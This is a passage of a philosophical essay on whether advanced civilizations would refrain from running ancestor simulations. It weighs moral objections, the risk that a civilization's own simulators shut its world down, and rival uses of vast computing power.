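| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

Dainton's remark that most people are glad to exist suggests that p is below one half. But the remark applies only to people who are alive now and old enough to have an opinion, and for much of history roughly half of all children died before adulthood. Someone who thinks that agony is far worse than ordinary happiness is good could accept that only one life in ten is bad and still reject the simulation as a whole. People can also value humanity's existence without wanting to create it again, just as parents can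 treasure a child without thinking that they ought to have another.

Even if the total is negative, a simulator could make it positive by relieving some of the suffering. Suppose that a good life has value g and that a tenth of lives are bad, each 12 times as bad as a good life is good. The average life is then worth 0.9g − 1.2g, or −0.3g. If the simulator relieves enough suffering to make the bad lives only 8 times as bad, the average rises to 0.1g. This objection therefore rules out only simulations that leave enough suffering to keep the total negative.

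If copies count separately, running a history many times multiplies both the good and the suffering in it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes people who create simulated lives in an isolated computer purely because they think a typical human life is good in itself. They can run the same community many times or run many different communities. If identical copies add nothing, only running different communities does any good. An exact replay of our own past would then do no new harm, since its suffering has already happened. But missing records make an exact replay practically impossible, and any altered history would contain new suffering.

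*Law without law* (2017) takes the more unusual position that running a closed simulation merely displays a world that already exists mathematically. On this view, people who start a simulation full of torture do not cause the suffering in it. By the same reasoning, starting a happy simulation would not benefit its inhabitants, so the theory would undermine both the moral objection and Dainton's suggested duty. A simulator would need to be very confident in the theory to risk torturing billions of people.

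### Lives too bad to create

Someone could believe that history is good on balance and still refuse to repeat it. If 1 percent of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had lives worse than never having lived, a complete history contains a billion such lives. The happiness of the other 99 billion people does nothing for that billion. Bostrom and Shulman accept a principle of this kind, that people should try not to create a mind that will probably be miserable, even if the mind itself approves.

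The obvious reply is that most people don't think it is wrong to have children, although they know that every child will suffer and some will have terrible lives. The scale of a simulation doesn't by itself defeat this comparison. Some of 100 billion simulated people would certainly have terrible lives, but so will some of the children born in any country where millions of people have children. Each simulated person might face the same odds of a terrible life as a child born in the period being simulated.

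Unlike parents, a simulator can choose to create people in a world without cancer or war. We would blame parents who could prevent a child's agonizing illness with no effort and chose not to. A simulator who closely follows the historical record also knows in advance that certain people will grow up in slavery or die in a particular massacre, whereas parents know only the odds. So the comparison with parents supports creating people, but not leaving their worst suffering in place when the simulator could remove it.

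A stricter version of the objection would forbid creating anyone who will suffer seriously. It would rule out simulating nearly every recognizable human history, edited or not, but it would also make having children wrong. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, though a civilization that had always accepted it would probably have died out before it could build the computers needed to run simulations.

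### Removing the worst suffering

Turchin and colleagues suggest that even a benevolent AI might simulate the past if it switched off people's experiences during periods of intense pain. Simulators could achieve a similar effect by skipping those periods and giving people false memories of them, a possibility Bostrom describes. He notes that this allows a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and all our memories of suffering are illusions, though nobody can take this idea seriously while in pain.

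Suppose that intense pain takes up one hour in every thousand of human life. Removing it from a complete simulated history would eliminate 5 billion of 5 trillion years of experience. A rule that required this editing would barely reduce the number of simulated people, and nearly all of them would still have experiences like ours most of the time.

However, while a person's experience is switched off, an unconscious program would have to make the body scream, plead or fight, and it might not do this accurately. Errors would matter most to researchers, because people's reactions to pain affect what happens next. Grief, fear and humiliation can also last for years, so a simulator who removed all of them would have to switch off experience for much more than one hour in a thousand.

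A simulator could prevent the events that cause suffering. A twentieth century without its worst famines would still be a variation on our history, and by Bostrom's definition it could count as an ancestor simulation. But a past without disease, war or bereavement would be so different that its people might no longer resemble us. Between these extremes, the simulator has to decide how much suffering the simulation's purpose justifies.

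### Compensation afterward

Simulators could also make up for the suffering later. Bostrom points out that they could reward simulated people in an afterlife. This might take little computing power. Giving each of the 100 billion people in a history another 1,000 good years would multiply the total computation by 21. By the 2003 paper's high estimate, one planet-sized computer would then need about a third of a millisecond instead of 15 microseconds. If consciousness depends on cell chemistry, the same computer would need about nine hours instead of 25 minutes.

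Compensation could give everyone a life that is good overall, which would answer the objection about totals and perhaps the one about lives too bad to create. But compensating someone for an injury doesn't always make it right to inflict it. A person who breaks a stranger's leg and then gives them a fortune has still done wrong, even if the stranger ends up better off.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss compensation in a case where the harm has a better justification. People may have to restrict early AI systems for public safety, and could save copies of those systems to compensate them later, because the benefits can't safely come first. A simulator who recreates the Black Death out of curiosity has no safety reason to delay the benefits, and could give the same people a thousand good years without the plague. Restoring the dead may be different if a person's suffering is part of what made them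 who they were. Even then, the simulator would have to show that memories of the suffering wouldn't be enough.

### Deception and consent

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest that a taboo might also arise because a society considers it unethical to create conscious beings, deceive them about their situation and keep them cut off from the real world. Anyone who runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people for thousands of subjective years, and Dainton takes this objection more seriously than any based on the total amount of suffering.

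Telling simulated people that they are simulated would usually defeat the purpose of an ancestor simulation. Jenkins's paper on historical simulations, whose conclusion is quoted in Laboratorium's *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* (2006), argues that the people inside must not know, because otherwise their behavior would not be genuine. If this kind of deception is always wrong, an objection to it rules out practically every ancestor simulation, including painless ones.

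It is less clear that the deception is a grave wrong. Dainton argues that the inhabitants of a simulation with many conscious people share a world they can investigate and argue about, much as we do. A simulated farmer can be right about which field is his and who his children are, and mistaken only about what his world is ultimately made of. People in an unsimulated universe might be equally ignorant of that. Dainton thinks future simulators could decide that the wrong isn't serious enough to outweigh the "boon of existence", though he doesn't rule out the opposite decision.

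Not telling people that they are simulated seems less objectionable than actively interfering with their minds. Bostrom's simulators might edit the memory of anyone who noticed an anomaly, which is closer to lying. Giving people false memories of suffering would be the same kind of deception, so a simulator who did this to avoid the objections about suffering would strengthen the one about deception.

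Simulated people also don't consent to being created, but neither does anyone else, because nobody can be asked before they exist. Bostrom and Shulman therefore propose that if a mind will be able to judge its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it will probably approve. Many simulated people might approve if they learned that they were simulated. But a simulator who controls their minds could make them approve of almost anything, and Bostrom and Shulman warn against relying on engineered consent.

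Consent is easier to obtain from people who already exist. In one of Dainton's examples, someone in the 22nd century spends two days in a simulation of the Napoleonic Wars, believing throughout that it is real. Dainton sees nothing wrong with this delusion because the traveler chose it. In principle, volunteers could fill a complete history the same way. If ten billion people each agreed to live ten 50-year lives, they could fill all 100 billion roles.

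However, a simulation populated only by volunteers would need people to volunteer for the lives of slaves and dying children. Dainton also notes that on some views of personal identity, nobody survives a sudden, radical change of memory and personality. If so, the person who lives the simulated life is not the one who volunteered, and never agreed to it.

People who are copied might also have a moral claim. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* uses *Star Trek* stories about people who make interactive copies of their colleagues to argue for such a right. It bases the right mainly on a person's authority over their own life, so the person copied doesn't have to prove that the copy caused harm. Such a right would count against reconstructing particular ancestors without their permission. It wouldn't protect an invented medieval farmer, and most people in an ancestor simulation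 would be largely invented because so little evidence about real ancestors survives.

### Using people as means

The remaining objection is that simulators create people to serve someone else's purposes. Immanuel Kant's ethical principle forbids treating people merely as a means, so it can allow creating them partly for a purpose. Parents may want help on a farm or company in old age and still care about their children for their own sake. In the same way, a historian could learn from simulated people while making sure their lives went well.

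The strength of the objection therefore depends on why someone runs a simulation and how they treat the people in it. It is strongest against a study that creates billions of people, records what they do and erases them. It has little force against someone who wants to restore the dead for their own sake, or who creates lives for the reason given in *Replication Ethics*.

Bostrom and Shulman are firmer about entertainment, and say nobody should create suffering digital minds for that purpose. Contented digital actors could play characters in pain, as human actors do, as long as the performance doesn't create an inner character who really suffers. Systems that imitate suffering without feeling it might also be acceptable. Bostrom and Shulman allow that some limited harms might be justified if treating humans or animals the same way would be permissible in similar circumstances. But they expect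 fewer exceptions for digital minds, because it may be easier to design minds that achieve the same goals without suffering.

An exception for research is easier to justify if lives depend on the results. White thinks a civilization may need large-scale simulations to avoid destroying itself. Even if that need could justify some harm, a civilization that has already reached maturity would have a much weaker excuse for simulating its ancestors.

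Animal research offers a partial model for deciding such cases. Under its standard "3R" principles, scientists should replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. In *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans*, researchers presented animal research professionals with a scenario in which aliens apply these principles to humans without asking for consent. One participant said that scientists who can't ask their subjects can still look for signs of assent or dissent. Another wanted to work only with species or individuals able to agree.

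Simulators who followed the 3R principles would use unconscious models where possible, run no more histories than they needed, and remove avoidable pain. They would run fewer ancestor simulations, but not necessarily none, because the principles would allow a study if the simulators could show that answering their question required conscious people. Simulators who required consent from everyone in a simulation would have to rely on volunteers.

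### Pearce's argument that nobody would recreate suffering

The philosopher David Pearce hopes that our descendants will use biotechnology to abolish suffering. On his website HedWeb, he replies to the objection that they might bring it back by running ancestor simulations. He thinks the plan sounds reasonable only because of how people describe it. He asks whether our descendants would recreate Auschwitz, slavery, torture and witch-burning, since an ancestor simulation would include them. Because each run needs so little computing power, the simulators might repeat these things countless times.

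Describing ancestor simulations as recreating history's suffering is accurate but leaves out everything good they would recreate. One could just as selectively describe our descendants as recreating every happy childhood and every piece of music. This kind of description can also make ordinary decisions sound monstrous, since anyone who has a child creates a person who will fall ill, grieve and die.

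Pearce anticipates the reply that most people value life despite its troubles. He attributes this partly to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever already exists. We care for people with terrible diseases, but we don't set out to create more people who have them, and nobody would choose to repeat their last toothache. He also argues that simulators who want to create valuable lives should create the best ones they can, so beings who know how to build paradises would have no reason to settle for a world like ours. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* similarly holds that much of the future's expected positive value lies in scenarios with large-scale virtual paradises.

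This is a good answer to Dainton's suggestion that it might be immoral not to create ancestor simulations. If simulators have a duty to create happy people, they can fulfill it better by creating people much happier than our ancestors. But it doesn't address other motives for running ancestor simulations. A historian could simulate medieval lives to study them without thinking they are the best possible lives, and a grieving descendant might want to recreate a particular person even if someone else would be happier.

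Pearce bases his prediction about behavior on empathy. He argues that failing to understand what others feel is an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one, so minds that become more intelligent should also become more empathetic. He finds it "inconceivable" that beings who really understood what it is like to burn alive would recreate the experience.

Understanding pain may not be enough to make someone want to prevent it, however. A skilled torturer may know well what the victim feels. Pearce could reply that nobody who fully grasped the pain would remain indifferent, but that assumes the point in dispute. A civilization that had abolished suffering generations ago might also understand it less well than we do, because its members would never have felt it. Some of them might be curious about what their ancestors went through.

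Critics also say that we can't predict the motives of such advanced beings. Pearce answers that if their motives are unfathomable, we have no reason to expect ancestor simulations, which are one option among an immense number. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that advanced beings would run these simulations. But a civilization with planet-sized computers can pursue billions of projects at once, so it wouldn't have to choose between this one and the others. And if we know nothing about its values, we can't assume that compassion would stop it from running them.

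### What the law might do

Jenkins expects a future society to overcome the legal obstacles as well as the ethical ones. Laboratorium jokes that this would take robot lawyers and robot philosophers. A society could overcome a legal obstacle by repealing a ban or by meeting the law's conditions. A law against cruelty to simulated people, for example, would still allow someone to run a history in which those people were treated well enough.

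Dainton considers whether people might ban lifelike simulations for a selfish reason, so that nobody has to doubt whether their own life is real. He gives three reasons to expect such a ban to fail: the public and powerful companies would oppose it, most people wouldn't take the danger seriously until billions of simulations already existed, and nobody could be sure that later generations would keep it.

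The first two reasons apply mainly to recreational trips, in which the traveler may be the only conscious person involved. Lawmakers could allow these trips and still forbid simulations of whole populations, which have fewer customers and many more potential victims. The third reason also applies to a moral ban, because the ban would have to last as long as anyone had computers that could run the simulations.

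Bostrom and Shulman suggest that enforcing such a law would require society to supervise any hardware capable of running digital minds, since someone could secretly create, imprison and abuse them inside a private computer. An equivalent of child protection services could perhaps do this. To protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that has full access to the computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its other memories. Everyone could check the inspector's source code. A civilization might build this system to protect its own digital citizens and then easily use it against ancestor simulations, although Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography could help people evade inspection.

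Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, also treats protecting conscious brain emulations as more a matter of institutions than of individual ethics, and concludes that several competing institutions are more likely to protect them than one central authority. That may be right for emulations that already exist, but preventing anyone from running an ancestor simulation would be harder with many independent authorities, because only one would have to permit it.

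### Why civilizations might agree

A moral objection would make the second possibility true only if nearly all mature civilizations accepted a version of it that rules out edited histories, and enforced it. They might agree on this if there are moral truths that advanced minds discover much as they discover mathematics. Civilizations that never met would then reach the same conclusion.

Moral truths would lead all advanced civilizations to abstain from ancestor simulations only if such truths exist, advanced minds find them and act on them, and they forbid these simulations even in edited form. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that discoverable moral truths exist, a 50 percent chance that nearly all mature minds would obey them, and a 30 percent chance that they forbid every ancestor simulation. The chance of universal abstention for this reason is then 7.5 percent. The last estimate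 is especially uncertain, since advanced minds could instead all conclude that creating good lives is permissible, or even a duty.

Shared circumstances could lead civilizations to behave similarly even if there is no moral truth. Facal, for example, argues that the need to cooperate spreads concern for others. Bostrom describes another pressure that might apply everywhere. If nobody can be sure that their world isn't simulated, everyone has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them on moral grounds. Even the unsimulated civilization would then have a reason to behave well, which would strengthen everyone else's reason to do so. Bostrom calls this a "truly virtuous circle".

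But this pressure doesn't clearly favor abstaining. Anyone who could judge us this way is running a simulation, so they presumably don't think it is always wrong. They might expect us to treat our own simulated people as we want them to treat us. For someone who is glad to exist, that could mean creating people and giving them good lives.

Civilizations might also fail to agree on whether creating simulated people who suffer is wrong. Humans share a biology and much of their history, yet they disagree about what they owe to animals, and factory farming continues although its effects on animals are well known. They also disagree about how to treat AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, banned extreme cruelty toward its models, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, opposes protecting model welfare because he thinks it would make AI systems very hard to control.

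Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively, and a reply in *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* describes them as the working outline of an abandoned book. A commenter there worries that humanity may be unable to coordinate around principles even as strong as these. Today's disagreements give little support to the idea that knowledge and technology alone lead to moral agreement, though they are weak evidence about civilizations that may have millions of years to think. Pearce concedes that predicting ever wider compassion can sound utopian, and that the historical record makes dystopias easier to imagine.

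A rule against pointless cruelty seems the easiest for civilizations to agree on, because they could still run simulated histories that are painless or in which the inhabitants are compensated for their suffering. A rule against creating any deceived population would prevent those simulations too, but accepting it would mean rejecting lives that the people living them might be glad to have.

The number of simulations wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of people who accept the stronger rule, because those who think ancestor simulations benefit the people inside have a reason to run as many as they can. If each history takes little computing power, a few such people could run enough simulations that most people would be simulated, as could a few people who broke a ban. Pearce would expect them to build paradises instead, and someone who wanted only to create happy lives probably would.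 But someone who believed that the dead deserve another life would still have a reason to simulate the past.

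## Fear of being shut down as a reason to abstain

A civilization might refuse to run ancestor simulations to protect itself, even if it cared nothing for the people in them. Its own world might be a simulation, and whoever runs it might switch it off if the inhabitants began running simulations too. Greene analyzes this danger, called termination risk, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that this risk makes Bostrom's second possibility highly probable.

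The argument has five steps:

1. No mature civilization can be sure that its world isn't a simulation.
2. If it is one, any simulation the civilization runs adds to the load on the computers that run its world.
3. The simulators may end that world to save computing power or to protect themselves.
4. Losing its world would be far worse for the civilization than going without ancestor simulations, so it should abstain.
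5. Every other civilization that can't rule out being simulated has the same reason to abstain.

The first four steps come mainly from Greene, while Harris uses the fifth to conclude that mature civilizations are very unlikely to run ancestor simulations.

### Why simulators might end a world

Greene imagines a computer that simulates its owner using that same computer. The simulated computer has to run the same simulation, which contains another, so the program never finishes. An ancestor simulation doesn't have to include a copy of the machine that runs it, but the outer computer would still soon run out of capacity if each of a billion simulated histories started a billion more. Programmers today usually stop a program that exhausts a computer's resources, because that is simpler and safer than having it modify itself. Simulators doing research would have another reason to stop it, since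 changing the simulated people or their physics could spoil the results.

A civilization might try to avoid the problem by programming its simulations to end before the people inside can run their own. Greene points out that this would be evidence that its own simulators had done the same.

Harris adds that a civilization could be in danger even if its own simulations took little computing power. The people in them might run further simulations, and so on, until a "back-breaking simulation" overloaded one of the computers supporting the rest. Shutdowns could also begin before any computer reached its limit, because a simulated civilization that feared its own simulators might end any of its simulations whose inhabitants started running simulations of their own.

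Harris doesn't think more efficient computing would remove the danger. A civilization that found a very efficient way to run simulations would have learned how computing works in its own world. If that world were simulated, the civilization still wouldn't know how much computing power its simulators had or were willing to use.

### Greene's decision problem

Greene illustrates the choice with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past. They take a few seconds and seem completely real to the Margaret inside. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it. Margaret values seeing the results at 1 if she is real, being terminated at −1, and not running the program at 0.

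Suppose the program runs a million simulations and every simulated Margaret reasons as the real one does. If Margaret runs the program, she should expect that every simulated Margaret does too, so her chance of being the real one is about one in a million and her expected payoff is almost −1. Since she gets 0 if she abstains, evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how well things are likely to go given that one performs it, recommends abstaining.

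Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. With these payoffs, Margaret should run the program if she thinks it has less than a 50 percent chance of ending her. But her estimate of that chance depends on what she expects to do. The more she leans toward running the program, the more reason she has to think that she is simulated and that running it would be fatal. Leaning toward abstaining has the opposite effect. Some causal decision theorists hold that their theory gives no stable recommendation in cases like this. Greene thinks that Margaret has strong reasons to abstain, to believe that she isn't simulated, and not to create the program in the first place.

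A real civilization wouldn't know that running simulations was fatal, but it would have much more to lose than Margaret. Greene draws on scientific practice to argue that nobody should run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. He writes that if physicists had found even a 0.001 percent chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster, only extreme rewards could have justified running it.

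If losing the world is L times as bad as running simulations is good, the risk is worth taking only if the chance of causing a shutdown is below

1/(L + 1)

For Margaret, L is 1 and the limit is one half. If L is a million, the limit is about one in a million. Under that limit, a civilization that gave a 20 percent chance to being simulated, as Bostrom did in 2005, could run simulations only if it thought that simulators would shut down fewer than about one in 200,000 of the worlds that ran their own simulations.

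### Whether every civilization would choose the same way

One might doubt that civilizations would be so careful, given how humans have handled nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris replies that those failures plausibly come from ignorance and difficulty cooperating, more than from indifference to survival. He compares them to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by making the harmful choice whatever the others do. Suppose two countries each get 3 if neither arms and 1 if both do, but if only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by arming, but both are worse off if both arm than if neither does.

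Harris thinks ancestor simulations are different because a civilization that runs them endangers itself. A civilization therefore gains by abstaining even if no other does, so it doesn't need a treaty or trust in others. He acknowledges that simulations might have strategic uses, but doubts that these would outweigh the risk.

This argument is convincing for civilizations in separate worlds, but much less so for the members of a single civilization. Someone who runs a simulation gets all the enjoyment, while almost all of the possible loss falls on other people. If thousands of others are already running simulations, one person who abstains barely makes the world safer. The members of each civilization therefore still face a coordination problem. Two civilizations in the same simulated universe could face it too, since either could cause a shutdown that destroyed both.

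Bostrom replies to Harris that the convergence on abstaining would have to be very strong. Most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of mature civilizations cared more about creating simulations than about the risk of being shut down, or if a few members occasionally ran them against their civilization's interests. Turchin and colleagues had similarly argued, before Harris's paper appeared, that at least some civilizations would accept the risk.

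Greene partly answers the worry about individuals by arguing that the civilizations that reach maturity would generally be those that fear annihilation and can stop individuals from causing it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard make a similar point about destructive technology. Sentience Institute's report on simulations and catastrophic risks suggests that if advanced civilizations generally abstain, they are probably very risk-averse and have either central control or near-universal compliance with their rules.

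Surviving other dangers doesn't show that a civilization would avoid running simulations for fear of being shut down. A civilization that is careless with weapons may destroy itself, but nobody can shut down an unsimulated world. Whether any simulations exist depends on unsimulated civilizations, and shutdowns never eliminate the reckless ones among them.

### Civilizations confident that they are unsimulated

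A civilization that was sure its world was unsimulated would have no reason to fear being shut down, but it is hard to see how it could be sure. Greene argues that no experiment could prove that a world is unsimulated, because simulators could program any result. He and Bostrom think that a civilization about to run its own ancestor simulations would have strong evidence that it was itself simulated.

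Thomas disputes this, because most simulated worlds may contain no simulations. In one of his examples, the unsimulated world runs 100 simulations, each of those runs another 100, and the last ones run none. This makes 10,101 worlds, of which only 101 run simulations. Before considering whether their own world runs any, people in these worlds should put the odds that they are simulated at 10,100 to 1. If they find that it does, the odds fall to 100 to 1. This is evidence that they are unsimulated, as Thomas says, but in this example it is far too weak to reassure them.

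Fear of being shut down would be a much stronger reason to abstain if simulators ended every world that tried to run simulations. But a single successful run would then show that a civilization was unsimulated, and it could run billions more without fear. Harris agrees that success is evidence against being in a simulation that prevents further simulations, but points out that it isn't evidence against being in one that allows them. Even so, the first run might be the only one that took much courage, because a civilization that was reckless once and survived could decide that caution was unnecessary.

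### Simulators who limit computing power instead

Simulators could cap a simulated civilization's computing power instead of ending its world. Bostrom points out in his FAQ that even if they ended the civilization, they wouldn't have to end the people in it. If simulators did either, most civilizations might be simulated and never run genuine simulations themselves. Unsimulated civilizations could simulate as many people as they liked without overloading their computers.

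Greene's concern about spoiling research is weaker here, because the researchers will have their data by the time the people in an ancestor simulation can run their own. But the researchers might then have no reason to continue the simulation. Bostrom warned in his 2003 paper that if simulating a mature civilization takes too much computing power, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become one. In that case, abstaining from running simulations would not prevent the shutdown.

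Abstaining also helps only if ancestor simulations would burden the simulator more than whatever else a civilization does with its computers. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network was performing about 10^23 operations per second in 2019, and think a simulator couldn't easily approximate them. By Bostrom's lowest estimate for a brain, that is about an eighth of the computation needed to simulate the brains of everyone alive at the time. A planet-sized computer would be far more demanding, even if it were proving theorems. In one second, it could perform as many operations as simulating about 67,000 complete human histories would require.

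Greene replies that other technologies need a limited and, in principle, predictable amount of computation, whereas nested simulations would multiply without limit if nobody stopped them. This difference seems smaller than he suggests. All the simulations running on a simulated computer share its capacity, however deeply they are nested. If the simulators model every logic element of that computer, the computation they need depends on its size, not on the program it runs. Ancestor simulations would need more computation than other programs only if the simulators could take shortcuts with those other programs.

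Turchin and colleagues propose a different precaution, simulating past minds only if they go on to a pleasant afterlife when the simulation ends. Greene assumes that our choices are evidence of what our simulators chose when he warns against programmed shutdowns. If he is right, treating simulated people generously would be evidence that our own simulators were generous. Greene considers whether simulators would upload us to paradise, but compares the idea to speculative theology because nobody can predict the moral beliefs of mature civilizations. Our choices are also weaker evidence of our simulators' choices if the simulators aren't human, which Turchin and colleagues think is likely.

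### Agents who would accept a shutdown

Some agents might not regard being shut down as a great loss. A referee of Greene's paper suggested that a shutdown could be much less bad than the destruction of an unsimulated world, because conscious life would continue outside the simulation. Greene answers that if we are unsimulated, there is probably also life elsewhere that would survive our destruction.

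Sentience Institute's report argues that every world will end eventually, and that from an impartial point of view, a shutdown now may be no worse than later generations losing their lives and projects. A civilization that expected its future to contain far more suffering than happiness might even want a shutdown, and the risk of termination would then be a reason to run simulations. The report warns, however, that trying to cause a shutdown too soon could be a grave mistake.

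Agents that care only about the unsimulated world would have no reason to fear being shut down. If their own world were simulated, shutting it down would destroy little that they care about, and if it weren't, nobody could shut it down.

### Why the argument needs civilizations to doubt their own reality

Harris points out the irony that civilizations in his argument abstain because they might be simulated, yet their abstention is a reason to think they aren't. They can still have reason to abstain, because even a small doubt can justify caution when the possible loss is enormous. But a civilization certain that all others abstained would conclude that nobody was simulating it and would lose this reason to abstain.

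Suppose that for every unsimulated mature civilization there are r simulated ones, all deciding whether to run simulations. Suppose also that simulators shut down every simulated civilization that runs its own, and that being shut down is a million times as bad as running simulations is good. A civilization that considers itself equally likely to be any of these should run simulations only if r is below one in a million. If they all reasoned this way, simulated civilizations would remain extremely rare and the second possibility would be true.

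If one unsimulated mature civilization in a million ignores the risk and runs a billion histories, each producing a civilization that faces the same decision, there will be a thousand simulated civilizations for every unsimulated one. Even though almost all unsimulated civilizations abstain, 99.9 percent of the civilizations facing the decision are then simulated, so their fear of being shut down is justified and gives them an excellent reason to abstain.

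The risk of being shut down is therefore a good reason for a civilization that values its survival to abstain. Unlike the moral objections, it applies even if the civilization doesn't care about simulated people. Whether all civilizations are likely to abstain depends on how many mature. If each unsimulated one independently has a 90 percent chance of being both cautious enough to abstain and able to control its members, the chance that all of them abstain is 59 percent if there are five, but only about 0.003 percent if there are a hundred.

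## What else the computing power could be used for

A civilization with no moral objection to ancestor simulations and no fear of being shut down might still prefer to use its computers for something else. Bostrom argues that the simulations would take only a minute fraction of its resources, so it would be able to run them. But it would choose to do so only if it valued them more than the best other use of the same computing power.

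### Affording simulations and wanting them

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky answers people who think superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system has energy to spare. He uses money to illustrate the difference between having resources and being willing to give them up. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he has $170 billion. He might spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, but his wealth would have little to do with that purchase. Even if he funded $77 projects at random, he would run out of money after about two billion, and there are far more possible projects than that.

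The small amount of computing power needed for an ancestor simulation matters only if a simulator has at least a slight interest in running one. Bostrom's remark that many people would run ancestor simulations if they could suggests that this interest exists, but a simulator might still prefer to use the computing power for other things it values.

### One part in 10^43

*How big is the cosmic endowment* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from the book *Superintelligence*, estimates how much computation a civilization could perform if it settled every reachable star and surrounded each with solar collectors to power computers. With about 10^20 stars, 10^47 operations per second at each, and 10^18 seconds of starlight, the total is 10^85 operations.

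At 10^36 operations per history, the high figure printed in the 2003 paper, a million ancestor simulations take 10^42 operations. That is one part in 10^43 of the 10^85 total, which Bostrom considers a conservative lower bound. If consciousness depends on cell chemistry, the share rises to roughly one part in 10^34. A commenter on the excerpt cites an upper bound of 1.35 × 10^120 for the total, which would reduce the first share to about one part in 10^78. Another commenter suggests dividing the total by a thousand or so in case alien civilizations take some of the stars.

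An agent that tries to get as much as possible of something should run the million histories if they increase its total by more than one part in 10^43. Information about possible rivals could easily provide that increase. If it had one chance in 10^30 of saving the agent a billionth of its resources, the expected gain would be one part in 10^39, or ten thousand times the increase needed. But if the histories do nothing for the agent's goal, it should run none, however little computing power they use.

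The agent could lose far more resources if it had to wait for the results before expanding into space. Matolcsi estimates that a one-year delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach. At that rate, a one-second delay could lose up to three parts in 10^16, more than 10^27 times the resources used by the computation itself. The agent could avoid this loss by launching its spacecraft first and running the histories while they travel.

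### An agent that maximizes one thing

A maximizer with some use for simulations might run a great many. Suppose it is estimating how common hostile rivals are, and that acting on an estimate from n histories loses it a share A/n of its resources on average, because more runs make its mistakes smaller. If each history takes a share c of its resources, its total loss is

A/n + cn

This is smallest when n = √(A/c). One history takes 10^36 of the 10^85 operations, so c is 10^-49. If A is only a ten-billionth, the best number of histories is about 3 × 10^19. In practice the agent would probably stop sooner, because extra runs don't correct mistakes in its model of how civilizations develop.

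A maximizer would want the working method that uses the least computing power. If it had no interest in consciousness, it would leave consciousness out even if that saved only microseconds, just as the simulator in Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality* trims detail to save computing power. The suggestion that simulators would use unconscious models is therefore most convincing for maximizers, provided that those models can answer their questions.

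### Happier minds as the rival use

A utilitarian civilization, one that wants as much happiness as possible, cares about conscious minds but has to ask whether historical people are the best ones to create. Pearce objects that simulators could build paradises instead. He adds on HedWeb that every simulation takes the place of some other simulated world unless computing resources are infinite.

Even if simulating history takes only a small share of a civilization's computing power, that power could create more value elsewhere. The computation needed for the 100 billion lives in one complete history could instead run 100 billion happier lives of the same length, if happier minds take no more computation. If a historical life is worth 1 on average and a life in paradise is worth 10, choosing the history forgoes 900 billion units of value. Halving the computation needed per mind would double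 the number of historical people the civilization could create, but also the number of happy people, so paradise would still produce ten times as much value.

The gap could be far wider. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), the researcher Brian Tomasik supposes that a small part of future experience might be 100 million times as intense as experience on Earth. If simulators could make happiness that intense, a thousand such lives would contain as much happiness as a complete history in which everyone was happy.

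*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, says that 10^85 operations are enough for 10^58 emulated human lives. Simulating human history once would displace only a tiny share of those, but a utilitarian would still count the loss as 100 billion happy lives. The people in *Replication Ethics* who create typical human lives because such lives are good would have the same problem, since they would have to believe that nothing better could run on the same computers.

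Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that even people who all accept classical utilitarianism could disagree about which experiences are best, because so many kinds are possible. But the second possibility only requires them to agree that the best experiences aren't those of medieval farmers, which seems much easier. They could then fill the universe with conscious minds without simulating anyone whose experiences resemble ours.

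A utilitarian civilization might still run ancestor simulations for information that would help it create more happiness later. That information would have to lead to more happiness than the civilization gave up by running the simulations, and the civilization would have good reason to use unconscious models or happier simulated people instead if they provided the same information.

### An agent whose wants can be satisfied

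Some agents want a thing less as they get more of it. A person may badly want one good meal a day but have little use for a tenth. Such an agent, with 10^85 operations available, would satisfy its strongest wants first, then its weaker ones, and might eventually act on a mild curiosity about its past.

A single study might satisfy an agent's curiosity about the past, but even one study of 9,900 histories per civilization would make most people simulated unless such agents were rare. An agent with no curiosity about the past would run no ancestor simulations, however much spare computing power it had. But it could lend some of that power to a curious agent without giving up anything else it wanted to do, so competing uses would give it no reason to refuse.

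Agents that are easily satisfied may not stay in control of their resources. Yudkowsky argues that a lazy agent might build a tireless maximizer to work for it, because that takes the least effort. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that people whose desire for more weakens might trade away most of their resources to people who always want more. The first group would give up distant galaxies, which aliens might already occupy, for a smaller but safer share near Earth. Even if that share included only one planet-sized computer, it would be enough for billions of ancestor simulations.

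### A society of many owners

The absence of ancestor simulations would be hardest to explain if many people with different tastes controlled the computing power. A single agent maximizing one goal would run none if it judged that other uses of the computing power served that goal better. In a society of ten billion owners, every owner would have to decide against running simulations, lack the means, or obey a ban.

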